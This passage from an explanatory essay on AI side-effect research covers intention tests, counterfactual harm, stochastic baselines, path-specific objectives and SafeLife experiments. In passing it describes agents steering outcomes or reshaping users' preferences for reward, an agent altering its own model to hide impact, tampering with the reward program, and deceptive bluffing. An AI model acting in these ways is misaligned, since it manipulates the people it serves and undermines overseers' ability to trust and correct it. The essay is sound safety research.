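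| Two delivery trips | spares the vase | 1.9 | 1.6 | no |
| Ten delivery trips | breaks the vase | 9.7 | 10 | yes |

The robot on two delivery trips spares the vase without intending to, so a small change in the rewards could put the vase at risk, and the robot would have no reason to protect it. The penalty makes the vase's survival a reason for the robot's choice. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, so an agent can intend only outcomes that lie on a path from its decision to its utility.

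An agent can foresee a side effect without intending it. Bob knows that Alice's car will be destroyed, and Ward and colleagues note that the legal idea of indirect intent would cover almost certain side effects like this one. In philosophical logic, *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) addresses a similar difficulty. It looks for rules under which agents intend some consequences of their plans but not every side effect they foresee, and argues that an earlier theory still counts too many as intended. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem. For someone designing an impact penalty, the distinction between intended and unintended effects helps to explain an effect but not to decide whether it matters, since Alice's car is destroyed whether or not Bob intends it.

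Ward and colleagues also turn the definition into a behavioural test that doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. If someone removed the vase before the first of ten trips, the delivery robot would no longer spend time breaking it. The robot in the toy room would still walk straight on.

They applied this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin at the end of a level. An agent that had always found the coin at the end kept running there even when researchers put the coin right in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour in that situation, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

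The test can mislead when the tester changes more than the outcome. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about, but taken at face value, the test implies that it had translated the text *in order* to teach the user to make explosives. The definition also covers only a single decision, and Ward and colleagues left extending it to several decisions for later work.

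### Effects the agent didn't foresee

Researchers still use these models in 2026, though not always to study side effects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition of intent to a system's design, to determine whether an outcome is the reason for the system's architecture.

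Carey's incentives describe policies that are optimal in the model, so they don't cover damage an agent does because it misunderstands its surroundings. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, such damage is unintended, because an agent can intend only effects it believes it can cause. Two other works from 2026 concern agents that have to predict the effects of their own actions. In one of them, *Unintended Consequences*, the agent doesn't know the true causal model. It assigns probabilities to possible models, intervenes on variables, observes some of the effects and updates its beliefs.

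*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) measures how much a correct causal model helps planners reach a goal while keeping other variables within safe limits. Both the goal and the limits concern variables downstream of the planner's actions. A planner that assumed its actions changed nothing violated the limits in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the environment, compared with 3.7% to 16% for a planner with the true equations. The planner with the true equations still made mistakes because it started from noisy observations and left random disturbances out of its predictions.

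## Which counterfactual is the right one when chance plays a part?

In a random world, doing nothing can lead to several outcomes, so the baseline is no longer a single state. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%.

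A penalty that compares only averages can miss an agent's effects when they cancel out. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives 90% of the time, so the penalty could grow with any departure from 90%. But suppose the agent turns the person away whenever they come, and breaks the vase itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase then survives 10% + 80% = 90% of the time, so the penalty is zero, even though the agent has saved the vase on 10% of occasions and broken it on another 10%.

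Another approach is to simulate inaction and check whether the vase ends up in the same state. One of the measures that Naiff and Goel discuss is the average distance between the actual state and a random baseline state. The result depends on whether the simulation uses fresh random numbers or repeats the chance events that actually occurred:

| What the agent does | Vase survives | Difference between averages | Chance of a mismatch, fresh random numbers | Chance of a mismatch, same chance events |
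|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0 | 18% | 0 |
| Turns the person away | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Breaks the vase on one in nine of the other occasions | 80% | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 0 | 18% | 20% |

With fresh random numbers, even an agent that does nothing receives a penalty, because the person may come in one world and stay away in the other. The agent can lower this penalty by turning the person away, which is interference. Only the last column gives the intended ranking.

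The future task reward has the same flaw in random worlds, because its algorithm runs the agent and the reference agent separately. Ignoring discounting, a future task that needs the vase gives a reward only if the vase has survived in both worlds. The vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent does nothing, but 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if the agent turns the person away.

### Fixing the random seed

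A simulator generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so running it again with the same seed repeats the same chance events. Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining their definition of interference so that the baseline policy must be best under each seed, not just on average, for an agent with no task.

In a structural causal influence model, this means holding the random inputs fixed. If uₜ stands for all the chance events at step *t*, the actual world and the comparison world develop as follows:

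sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

s′ₜ₊₁ = f(s′ₜ, nothing, uₜ)

Once the seed is fixed, both worlds are deterministic, so the earlier proof that no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy applies under each seed. Averaging over seeds preserves the result. This is an inference from the deterministic proof, and it holds only if the future task also uses the same seed in both worlds.

In a simulator, the training program can compute the penalty by running a second copy of the world with the same seed, without showing the agent the seed. The programmer has to tie each random number to a particular event. If the program instead takes the next number on a list, an action that uses an extra number changes the numbers used for all later chance events.

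The comparison also depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into events. Suppose *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent may move some chairs before the person arrives. In one program, the person knocks over the vase whenever *u* is below 0.1. In another, the person knocks it over when *u* is below 0.1 if the chairs are in their old places, and when *u* is above 0.9 if the agent has moved them. Both programs give a 10% chance of a broken vase whatever the agent does. But with the seed held fixed, moving the chairs changes whether the vase breaks for 20% of seeds in the second program and for none in the first.

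No experiment in a real room could show which program describes the room correctly, because nobody can run the same afternoon twice. On AXRP, Krakovna called the seed proposal "not very satisfying" for this reason and said interference in random worlds was one of the problems she would like others to solve.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, apply the same kind of comparison to a person's welfare. They define the harm an action does as the average amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, given what actually happened:

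h = E[ max( 0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome) ) ]

U is the person's utility, and the random inputs are the same in both worlds. The "max" ignores cases where the action made the person better off, as the truncated difference in relative reachability does. The agent then maximises U − λh.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so half of the patients it kills would otherwise have lived.

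| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10% |

If survival is worth 1, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers treatment 2's score to 0.7 and leaves treatment 1's at 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit. An agent with the penalty requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

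Penalizing harm is different from penalizing risk. In another of their examples, Alice has money in the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 however the market moves. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade. It changes the size of the investment or, if the penalty weight is high enough, cancels it, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm makes the trade if its penalty weight λ is above about 12, since the trade leaves Alice better off in every possible market. At lower weights, it multiplies her investment by 20, so this method still depends on choosing a suitable weight.

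Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and a penalty with λ = 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. A dose with a 2% smaller average effect reduced the expected harm by 90%. They calculated the harm by assuming that each patient's random response factors would have been the same without the drug.

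### What outcome data leave out

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, as ordinary cumulative reward does. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, one where another action would give at least as much utility with less harm. The theorem requires that there be at least two actions besides the default, and that the outcome matter enough to the person that no action alone determines how well off they are.

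For example, a designer could make the agent choose treatment 1 by subtracting extra reward for deaths after treatment 2. But if the agent moves to a population in which treatment 1 causes the allergic reaction and treatment 2 is harmless, both treatments still save 80% of patients. The agent therefore still chooses treatment 1, which now kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data look exactly like the old. A penalty that compares average outcomes also fails, because the averages haven't changed.

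The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that an agent is likely to encounter one. The same argument counts against the proposed remedy, because an agent that penalizes harm gets the same data in both populations and so needs some other source of information about which treatment causes the allergy. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has the causal model, and suggest using upper bounds on harm when it doesn't. These bounds can be loose. For example, the survival rates alone are consistent with treatment 2 killing anywhere from none to 20% of patients who would otherwise have lived.

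Adding an assumption can give a single answer. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies how an AI system and a clinician jointly affect a patient with sepsis. The researchers note that data generally can't identify the counterfactual effects they want to measure, so they assume "noise monotonicity", which roughly means that a higher random input never leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whatever the action. Under this assumption, everyone who would have lived without treatment 2 also lives with it, so the harm is zero instead of 10%. The paper also shows that a model can satisfy the assumption and still produce any outcome probabilities. Survival rates alone therefore can't disprove the assumption, but evidence about how a treatment works, such as an allergy test, could.

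### Who chooses the default?

How much harm an action does depends on the default action it is compared with. Leaving patients untreated harms 30% of them if the default is treatment 1, but nobody if the default is no treatment. Richens and colleagues use the first default for a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, and the second for a passing stranger with no duty to help. They give no general rule for choosing the default and leave it to whoever is asking the question, just as researchers choose what to compare a drug with in a trial.

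Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. In their account, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up with less than the default utility.
- Taking this action instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

To test whether an action caused an outcome, they change the action while keeping some other facts as they actually were. This matters when the same damage would have happened anyway. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Compared with inaction, the drone made no difference to the refugees. But if one holds fixed that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

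Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about the default and consider this a strength of their definition. Suppose a hospital's scanning system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The patient's family uses a doctor's diagnosis as the default, while the hospital uses what its best policy could have achieved. The definition identifies this disagreement but doesn't settle which default is right.

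In a reply, Richens and colleagues argue that this account attributes harm too often. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. If one holds fixed that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the soldier would have died either way.

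They also object to comparing an action with every alternative. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the follow-up by Beckers and colleagues, measures the size of a harm against the best alternative, though it sometimes weights the cases differently. Without these weights, patients who die after treatment 1 count as harmed if treatment 2 would have saved them. In the medical model above, that is 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 also harms 16% by this measure, so the measure cannot distinguish the two treatments.

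Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if the default is the standard treatment, a patient whom that treatment unexpectedly injures counts as unharmed. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison, and that choosing one doesn't imply it is safe.

To handle cases like the drone, Richens and colleagues count only the harm that travels along chosen causal paths. A harder objection to answer is that they have no formula for choosing the paths, so somebody has to make a moral judgement before doing the calculation. They describe a thief who steals $1 and thereby prevents a worse thief from stealing $2, and a shooter who kills a captive painlessly to spare him death by torture. The two causal models are identical, but Richens and colleagues exclude the effect on the other wrongdoer in the thief's case, so the thief counts as harmful, and include it in the shooter's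 case, so the shooter doesn't.

A single default is more practical for an impact penalty. If the penalty considered every alternative, it could penalize an idle agent whenever the agent might have helped someone. Checking every alternative is also infeasible in large problems.

### Small actions with vast consequences

Fixing the chance events works well for the vase but badly for chaotic systems such as the weather. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger could slightly alter the weather, which could delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper on the butterfly effect, points out that in such cases a tornado may occur only because a butterfly flapped its wings a month earlier, even though the tornado was equally *probable* whether or not it did.

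Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* include an AI system that must cool a data centre. Ordinary cooling disturbs the air and so changes where hurricanes strike. The system could instead steer hurricanes into industrial countries to stop those countries from emitting greenhouse gases. The number of hurricanes stays about the same in both cases.

Suppose ten hurricanes strike ten of a hundred places each year. Ordinary cooling randomly changes which places are hit, while steering sends all ten hurricanes to chosen cities.

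| Comparison with inaction | Ordinary cooling | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Places with a different fate, same chance events (average) | 18 | 18 |
| Total change in the places' probabilities of being struck | 0 | 18 |

With the chance events fixed, the penalty can't distinguish an attack from ordinary cooling, but comparing averages, which failed for the vase, distinguishes them perfectly.

Penalizing every unpredictable effect therefore gives the agent bad incentives. If the penalty is large, the agent never acts, because any action changes the weather. If the penalty is small enough for the agent to act, it no longer discourages much worse effects. In another of Filan's cases, causing an ice age displaces air molecules as much as ordinary cooling does. A measure based on regional averages would detect the ice age, but one that only counts hurricanes would not detect an agent steering them.

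Ignoring these effects is also dangerous, because a capable agent could cause large changes through small actions. In a case that Filan takes from Armstrong and Levinstein, a system makes breakfast for Charlie, whose vote will decide an election. By default, Charlie eats apricots and votes for Alice, but if he eats the biscuits he prefers, he votes for Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein would let the system serve biscuits. Filan is less sure, because a system that could decide many such outcomes might have great influence over the world.

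Chaos limits how far an agent could exploit this. AI Impacts points out that chaos makes some things impossible to predict reliably for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty. An agent can't use a butterfly to aim a tornado if it can't predict where the tornado will go, but Charlie's vote is much easier to predict than next month's weather.

Naiff and Goel propose penalizing only *predictable* impact, as judged by the agent's own model of the world. This allows ordinary cooling but penalizes steering hurricanes, because an agent has to predict where they will go in order to steer them. The vase trick shows that the comparison also has to use what the agent knows when it acts. Once the agent sees the person at the door, it can predict that the vase will break, so turning them away counts as a change. Breaking the vase when nobody is coming also counts as one. This refinement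 is an inference from the two examples, and it has a gap if the penalty covers the whole plan and uses only what the agent knew at the start. The agent could then lock the door in advance and break the vase on a random tenth of occasions, without ever learning whether anyone would have come, and the averages would still match.

Relying on the agent's own predictions creates further problems. The agent can predict more effects as its model improves, so an action that once carried no penalty may later carry a large one. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent also has an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear to have little impact.

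Krakovna considered both penalizing and ignoring butterfly effects problematic. She preferred that agents not cause them on purpose, even when the results are good, because people can't understand actions aimed at such distant results. If people could ask the system why it gave Charlie apricots when he wanted biscuits, and it had to act for reasons they could follow, it would be less able to influence his vote through breakfast. She didn't know whether this would work, and said there was still no good definition of which effects are butterfly effects.

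## Can an agent be kept from using part of the world as a means to reward?

An impact penalty gives the agent an incentive to hold the world near a baseline, which is the wrong incentive for some things. If a penalty covered Charlie's political opinions, a capable agent could lower it by keeping him away from anyone who might change his mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training the agent so that it has nothing to gain from either changing Charlie's opinions or preserving them.

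In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already distinguished a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Delicate and stable parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. People may disagree about which beliefs are better, or think it wrong for a designer to rank them. In other cases the difficulty is practical. If the delicate part is the program that computes the reward, an agent could alter the program so that it no longer punishes the alteration. If the delicate part is a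 share price, rewarding the agent for moving it may be illegal.

Removing an agent's motive to use a delicate part of the world makes that part safe only if it is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence on it is unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which is easy to take apart by pressing the right spots in the right way but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them toward many different views.

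The vase in the toy room is not stable, since the robot breaks it without having any use for a broken vase.

### Scoring the return as though the delicate part had been left alone

The method has four steps:

1. Split the state into a delicate part *z* and the rest, *s*.
2. Choose a default action or policy, and assume some policy for the agent's own later steps.
3. Work out how the delicate part would develop under the default. Call this forecast z̄.
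4. Score each action *a* by the return it would earn if *s* responded to the action but the delicate part followed z̄.

In symbols, the agent picks the action with the highest

E[ U(a, z̄) ]

where U is the total reward. This is a path-specific objective because it counts only the reward that reaches the agent along causal paths that avoid *z*. In the causal influence diagram used for training, no arrow leads from the action to the delicate part, either directly or through *s*, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. The real world still has those arrows, and the agent's actions still affect *z*.

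The delivery robot from the discussion of causal diagrams shows how this affects cumulative reward. Breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.3 on the first trip and raises it by 0.1 on every later trip. The path-specific scores below are an inference from the definition, with the vase as the delicate part and going round it as the default.

| Case | Ordinary return: break, go round | Path-specific score: break, go round | Path-specific agent's choice |
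|---|---|---|---|
| Ten delivery trips | 9.7, 9.1 | 8.8, 9.1 | go round |
| Toy room | 0.9, 0.81 | 0.9, 0.81 | break the vase |

On ten trips, the robot no longer counts the time it would save once the vase was gone, so breaking it is a pure loss. The same is true for a hundred trips, and the designer has no penalty weight to tune. The method changes nothing in the toy room, because none of the reward there depended on the vase.

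### Three ways to make the forecast

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for the delicate part. The policy and fixed-state baselines have rough counterparts among impact penalties, but the state baseline has none:

| Baseline | Forecast of the delicate part | Nearest baseline in an impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | what would follow from the present state under a trusted default policy | stepwise inaction with a rollout, if the default is to do nothing |
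| State | a rule for how the delicate part usually changes | none |
| Fixed state | no change from its present or initial value | starting state |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires simulating the whole system. The state baseline requires knowing only how the delicate part tends to change by itself. The fixed state is the crudest and works best when little would change anyway.

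Unlike an impact penalty, a path-specific objective gives the agent no reward for moving the world closer to the baseline. It calculates the reward using the forecast of the delicate part instead of the part's actual state, and the agent can't affect the forecast. On the sushi belt, a starting-state penalty gave the agent a reason to take the diner's food. An agent that treated the food as delicate and used the same fixed baseline would have no such reason, since saving the food would not raise its score. At worst, a poor forecast here would give the agent a wrong estimate of the reward it will earn.

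That protection holds only if the forecast does not depend, even indirectly, on the action under consideration. If the action could shift z̄, the agent would again have a motive to influence the delicate part.

### Pushing someone off the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river. The agent has three actions:

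| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, with a fixed baseline, so it scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. Under this scoring, barging doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long one.

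Farquhar and colleagues also tested a path-specific agent that acted at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. They compared the agents using a corrected return, which none of the agents could see and which subtracts 11 for barging.

| Agent | What it does | Actual return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
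| Path-specific, with random actions | takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The low actual return of 1 is intended, since the written reward leaves out the person's welfare. After an accident, the third agent takes the short way because the person is no longer in its path. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would have scored lower on the corrected return.

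A designer who foresaw the barging could penalize it, and any penalty above 9 would be enough. Farquhar and colleagues concede this and say they kept the example simple to show the mechanism.

The payoffs also show that the method constrains the agent very little. Barging and then taking the long way scores 1, the same as taking the long way at once, so only discounting or some other disadvantage to delay makes the agent leave the person alone. If the game had an action for pulling the person out of the water, the path-specific agent would have no reason to use it, although a penalty with an initial inaction baseline would give it one.

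The choice of default also matters. If the designer made barging the default, the forecast would show the person in the river. The agent could then score 10 by trying the short way, find it blocked, and try again at the next step for the same reason.

### Recommending articles

The second experiment uses a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built to study recommendation systems. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network picks an article for each user and gets a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. Users also become more interested in whatever type of article they see.

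Each network learns only from its latest recommendations, which by itself does not reward it for shaping users' tastes. Population-based training adds that incentive. It trains many networks side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. A network whose users have become predictable scores well, so it gets copied. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect in a prediction test where a bad guess now made later guesses easier. Ordinary training almost never produced the bad guess, but population-based training with many learners often did.

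Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but let the agent influence their loyalty, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that decides which networks to copy. With the fixed baseline, they computed this score as though users still had their original interests. With the policy baseline, they used the interests users would have had under random recommendations. With the state baseline, they assumed that each user's interest in their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

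Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a different remedy, context swapping, which moves the networks between separate copies of the simulation so that none benefits from the users it has changed. It worked in their small tests but not in the recommendation simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that it failed there because swapping eventually makes the networks more accurate. It slows learning at first, which holds back the drift in users' interests, but the later gain in accuracy makes those interests drift further.

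None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulation makes users like whatever they see. An accurate system keeps showing people the same topics, which narrows their interests faster, even when the narrowing earns it no reward. Users' interests in this simulation are therefore delicate but not stable. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the drift was harmful because they had no account of what users' interests should be.

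### Influence without a motive

Showing that something is stable would mean checking that no harmless-looking behaviour damages it, whereas one example of such damage is enough to show that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call stability a matter of degree. They connect the problem with an argument Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made in 2021.

Armstrong and Gorman imagine a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons. The matchmaking program can pair a new player with a strong opponent who carries either a cheap longsword or an equally good but expensive mace. A player who loses to the mace comes to believe it is better and buys one. To prevent this, the designer has the program predict purchases as though the player still held their original opinion of the weapons.

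The trouble is that players also learn to fight by watching their opponents:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's opinion | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | equally good | longsword |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | mace |
| Mace, with the original opinion put back | mace | equally good | never observed |

The program has to predict the last row, and its data fit two predictions. If players buy based on opinion, they will choose the cheaper longsword, and the program has no reason to prefer the mace. If they buy based on skill, they will choose the mace, so the program keeps sending in opponents with maces. It then treats players the same way a manipulative program would, although its objective doesn't depend on their opinions. If the expensive weapon had been another sword, players would have learned the same skill from either opponent,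 and the correction would have worked.

The researchers who had defined control incentives agreed that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. Armstrong answered that this case is worse than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if its goal were to influence the player's opinion.

One commenter defended the method with a case where it does help. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the reader leaves at the first one they don't click. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. A first post about pandas has only a 40% chance, but a reader who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they will click every later panda post. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas and changes its readers' tastes. The method scores posts by readers' original tastes, which would give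 the panda posts only 0.66 clicks, so the agent shows cats.

To fix the weapons game, the commenter proposed treating skill as delicate too. But each variable added to the list of delicate ones makes the program less able to sell anything, and the commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

### Ignoring the harm along with the gain

Scoring the return as though the delicate part were untouched also hides damage that would have reduced the agent's reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show this with clickbait, which pleases users briefly and then leaves them disillusioned with the site. A system that counts its actual future rewards serves proper news until the last step, because disillusioned users bring it less reward. A system that judges every step by the preferences users would have had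 without it doesn't account for the disillusionment, so it serves clickbait throughout.

This matters especially for an agent that collects reward for a long time, because it has more opportunities to exploit what it depends on and more reason to look after it. The method removes the incentive to do either.

In another of their examples, a man named Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judges by the preferences he would have had without its help encourages him to become one. This changes his preferences a great deal, in a direction he comes to regret, even though the assistant has no motive to change them. Carroll and colleagues therefore include side effects in their definition of an incentive to influence people, and they cite the recommendation experiment as evidence that many real settings are not stable.

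Cutting a path also removes good influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a defender that is usually strong can bluff when weak to deter an attack. Without the path from its action to the enemy's decision, the defender learned to retreat honestly when weak. In the second, the agent knows a number that another player has to bet on, and it earns reward only through that player's bet. With the path removed, every report scored the same, so the agent learned nothing. An alternative method, which rejects any new policy it finds deceptive, produced honest behaviour in both games. However, it needed a safe starting policy and had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

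### What the designer has to know

Experiments cannot measure a path-specific effect unless the effect takes a single step. Suppose the agent's first action changes some ordinary part of the world, such as which users visit a site. That change affects later reward directly, and the objective includes this effect. The change also affects users' later interests, but the objective requires computing those interests as if the agent had taken the default action. An experiment would therefore need the same set of visitors to be both the actual one and the one under the default action, which is impossible in a real trial.

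A simulator can keep an agent from using part of the world as a means to reward, if the designer is willing to assume how chance events would have turned out in the run that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate forecast of that part of the world removes the agent's motive to use it, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's action. An inaccurate forecast can still make the agent bad at its task.

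The designer also has to draw the causal graph and decide which parts are delicate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says that the correct variables and causal links for a training set-up are often ambiguous or counterintuitive. Beliefs and preferences are hard to observe, and deciding which of them an agent must not exploit is an ethical choice.

The MONA training method removes the control incentive on every later state, so nobody has to list the delicate ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept a loss of performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. They don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

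### Using the method with an impact penalty

A path-specific objective works better than a penalty for a person's opinions, provided the opinions are reasonably stable. A penalty would reward the system for preventing them from changing. For a vase in the robot's way, a penalty works better, since the robot breaks the vase without any incentive to.

The two methods can also be combined on the same object, which is useful when reward accumulates. Suppose the widget machine can knock down a wall. It earns 0.1 at once by selling the bricks, and another 0.1 at every later step because its route is shorter. As with the permanent damage to the factory, a single penalty would have to exceed 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, and 100 at 0.999, to deter the machine from knocking down the wall. If the designer scores the task reward as though the wall were still standing, the machine gains only the 0.1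 for the bricks, and a single penalty slightly above 0.1 is enough at any discount factor. This combination is inferred from the two methods, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The penalty in this example depends on the real wall, so it again gives the machine a motive to control the wall, this time to keep it standing. That is acceptable for a wall, but a penalty that depended on actual opinions would give the machine a motive to control them, which the path-specific objective was meant to prevent. A designer who uses both methods therefore has to keep the actual opinions out of the penalty. If the penalty uses a measure that depends on the whole state, such as attainable utility, the designer has to compute it from the forecast opinions instead.

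Neither method deals well with something both delicate and unstable, like the interests of the simulated readers. Carroll and colleagues tried forbidding the system to make people's preferences develop any differently than they would have without it. In most of their examples, the best remaining policy was to do nothing.

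## How have impact penalties worked on trained agents?

Most of the tests described so far used small grid worlds with one or two opportunities for damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger world, where an agent collects points over hundreds of steps and can do damage almost anywhere.

### A world of living cells

SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and some grow chaotically. The agent walks around a 26-by-26 grid and can create or destroy a cell next to it. The cells around it freeze while it is there, so it can ruin a moving pattern just by walking past.

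The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue square and 1 point for each red cell it removes. It loses the same points if its work comes undone. After completing half of its task, it can leave through an exit for one more point. In training, Wainwright and Eckersley treated the levels as one continuing task, so an agent that finished one level kept collecting reward in the next. The levels also contain green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the benchmark measures side effects by the damage to these patterns.

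Wainwright and Eckersley score that damage by comparing the agent's board at the end of the episode with one on which the agent never acted, which is an initial inaction baseline. Some boards contain "spawners" that create yellow cells at random, so comparing single boards would depend partly on luck. The researchers therefore run both boards for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the least effort needed to turn one set of averages into the other, as if the cells were heaps of earth to move. Destroying a pattern adds much more to the score than shifting it slightly.

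The score compares averages, so it would miss damage that cancels out over time, but it is mostly unaffected by the noise of a chaotic board. Wainwright and Eckersley use the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would just learn to avoid green cells.

### A penalty for every changed cell

The penalty used in training was cruder and had a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ whenever a cell changed from its starting value and got λ back if it restored the cell. The penalty did not cover the agent's own square or its goals. For 100 levels that each agent played ten times, the table gives the average share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns as a share of the possible damage. The last column gives the disturbance of the random yellow cells on boards with spawners, where even an agent that touches nothing scores about 10%.

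| λ | Creating cells | Removing cells | Removing cells, with spawners | Yellow cells disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48%, 35% | 76%, 27% | 76%, 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 48%, 33% | 70%, 21% | 70%, 23% | 91% |
| 1 | 42%, 21% | 70%, 19% | 29%, 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 26%, 13% | 49%, 12% | 1%, 1% | 11% |

On boards without spawners, λ = 1 was a fair compromise. It cut the damage by 40% in the creation task and 30% in the removal task, and the agents still did most of what they had done before.

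In levels with spawners, the penalty caused large-scale interference. At λ = 0.5, the agents destroyed new yellow cells to keep the board near its starting state, and spent 988 steps on a level that had taken them 131. Krakovna and colleagues had predicted this behaviour using the example of a conveyor belt carrying one dish of sushi.

The penalty did worst on navigation levels, where the agent only has to reach the exit. It can walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon grow back. A penalty weight of just 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 7% and did not reduce the damage to green patterns.

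More training didn't eliminate side effects either. As the unpenalized agents learned their task, their side effects fell by 30% to 50% and then leveled off. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute some of the remaining damage to clumsiness, but most of it to a reward that gave the agents no reason to be careful.

### One random auxiliary reward

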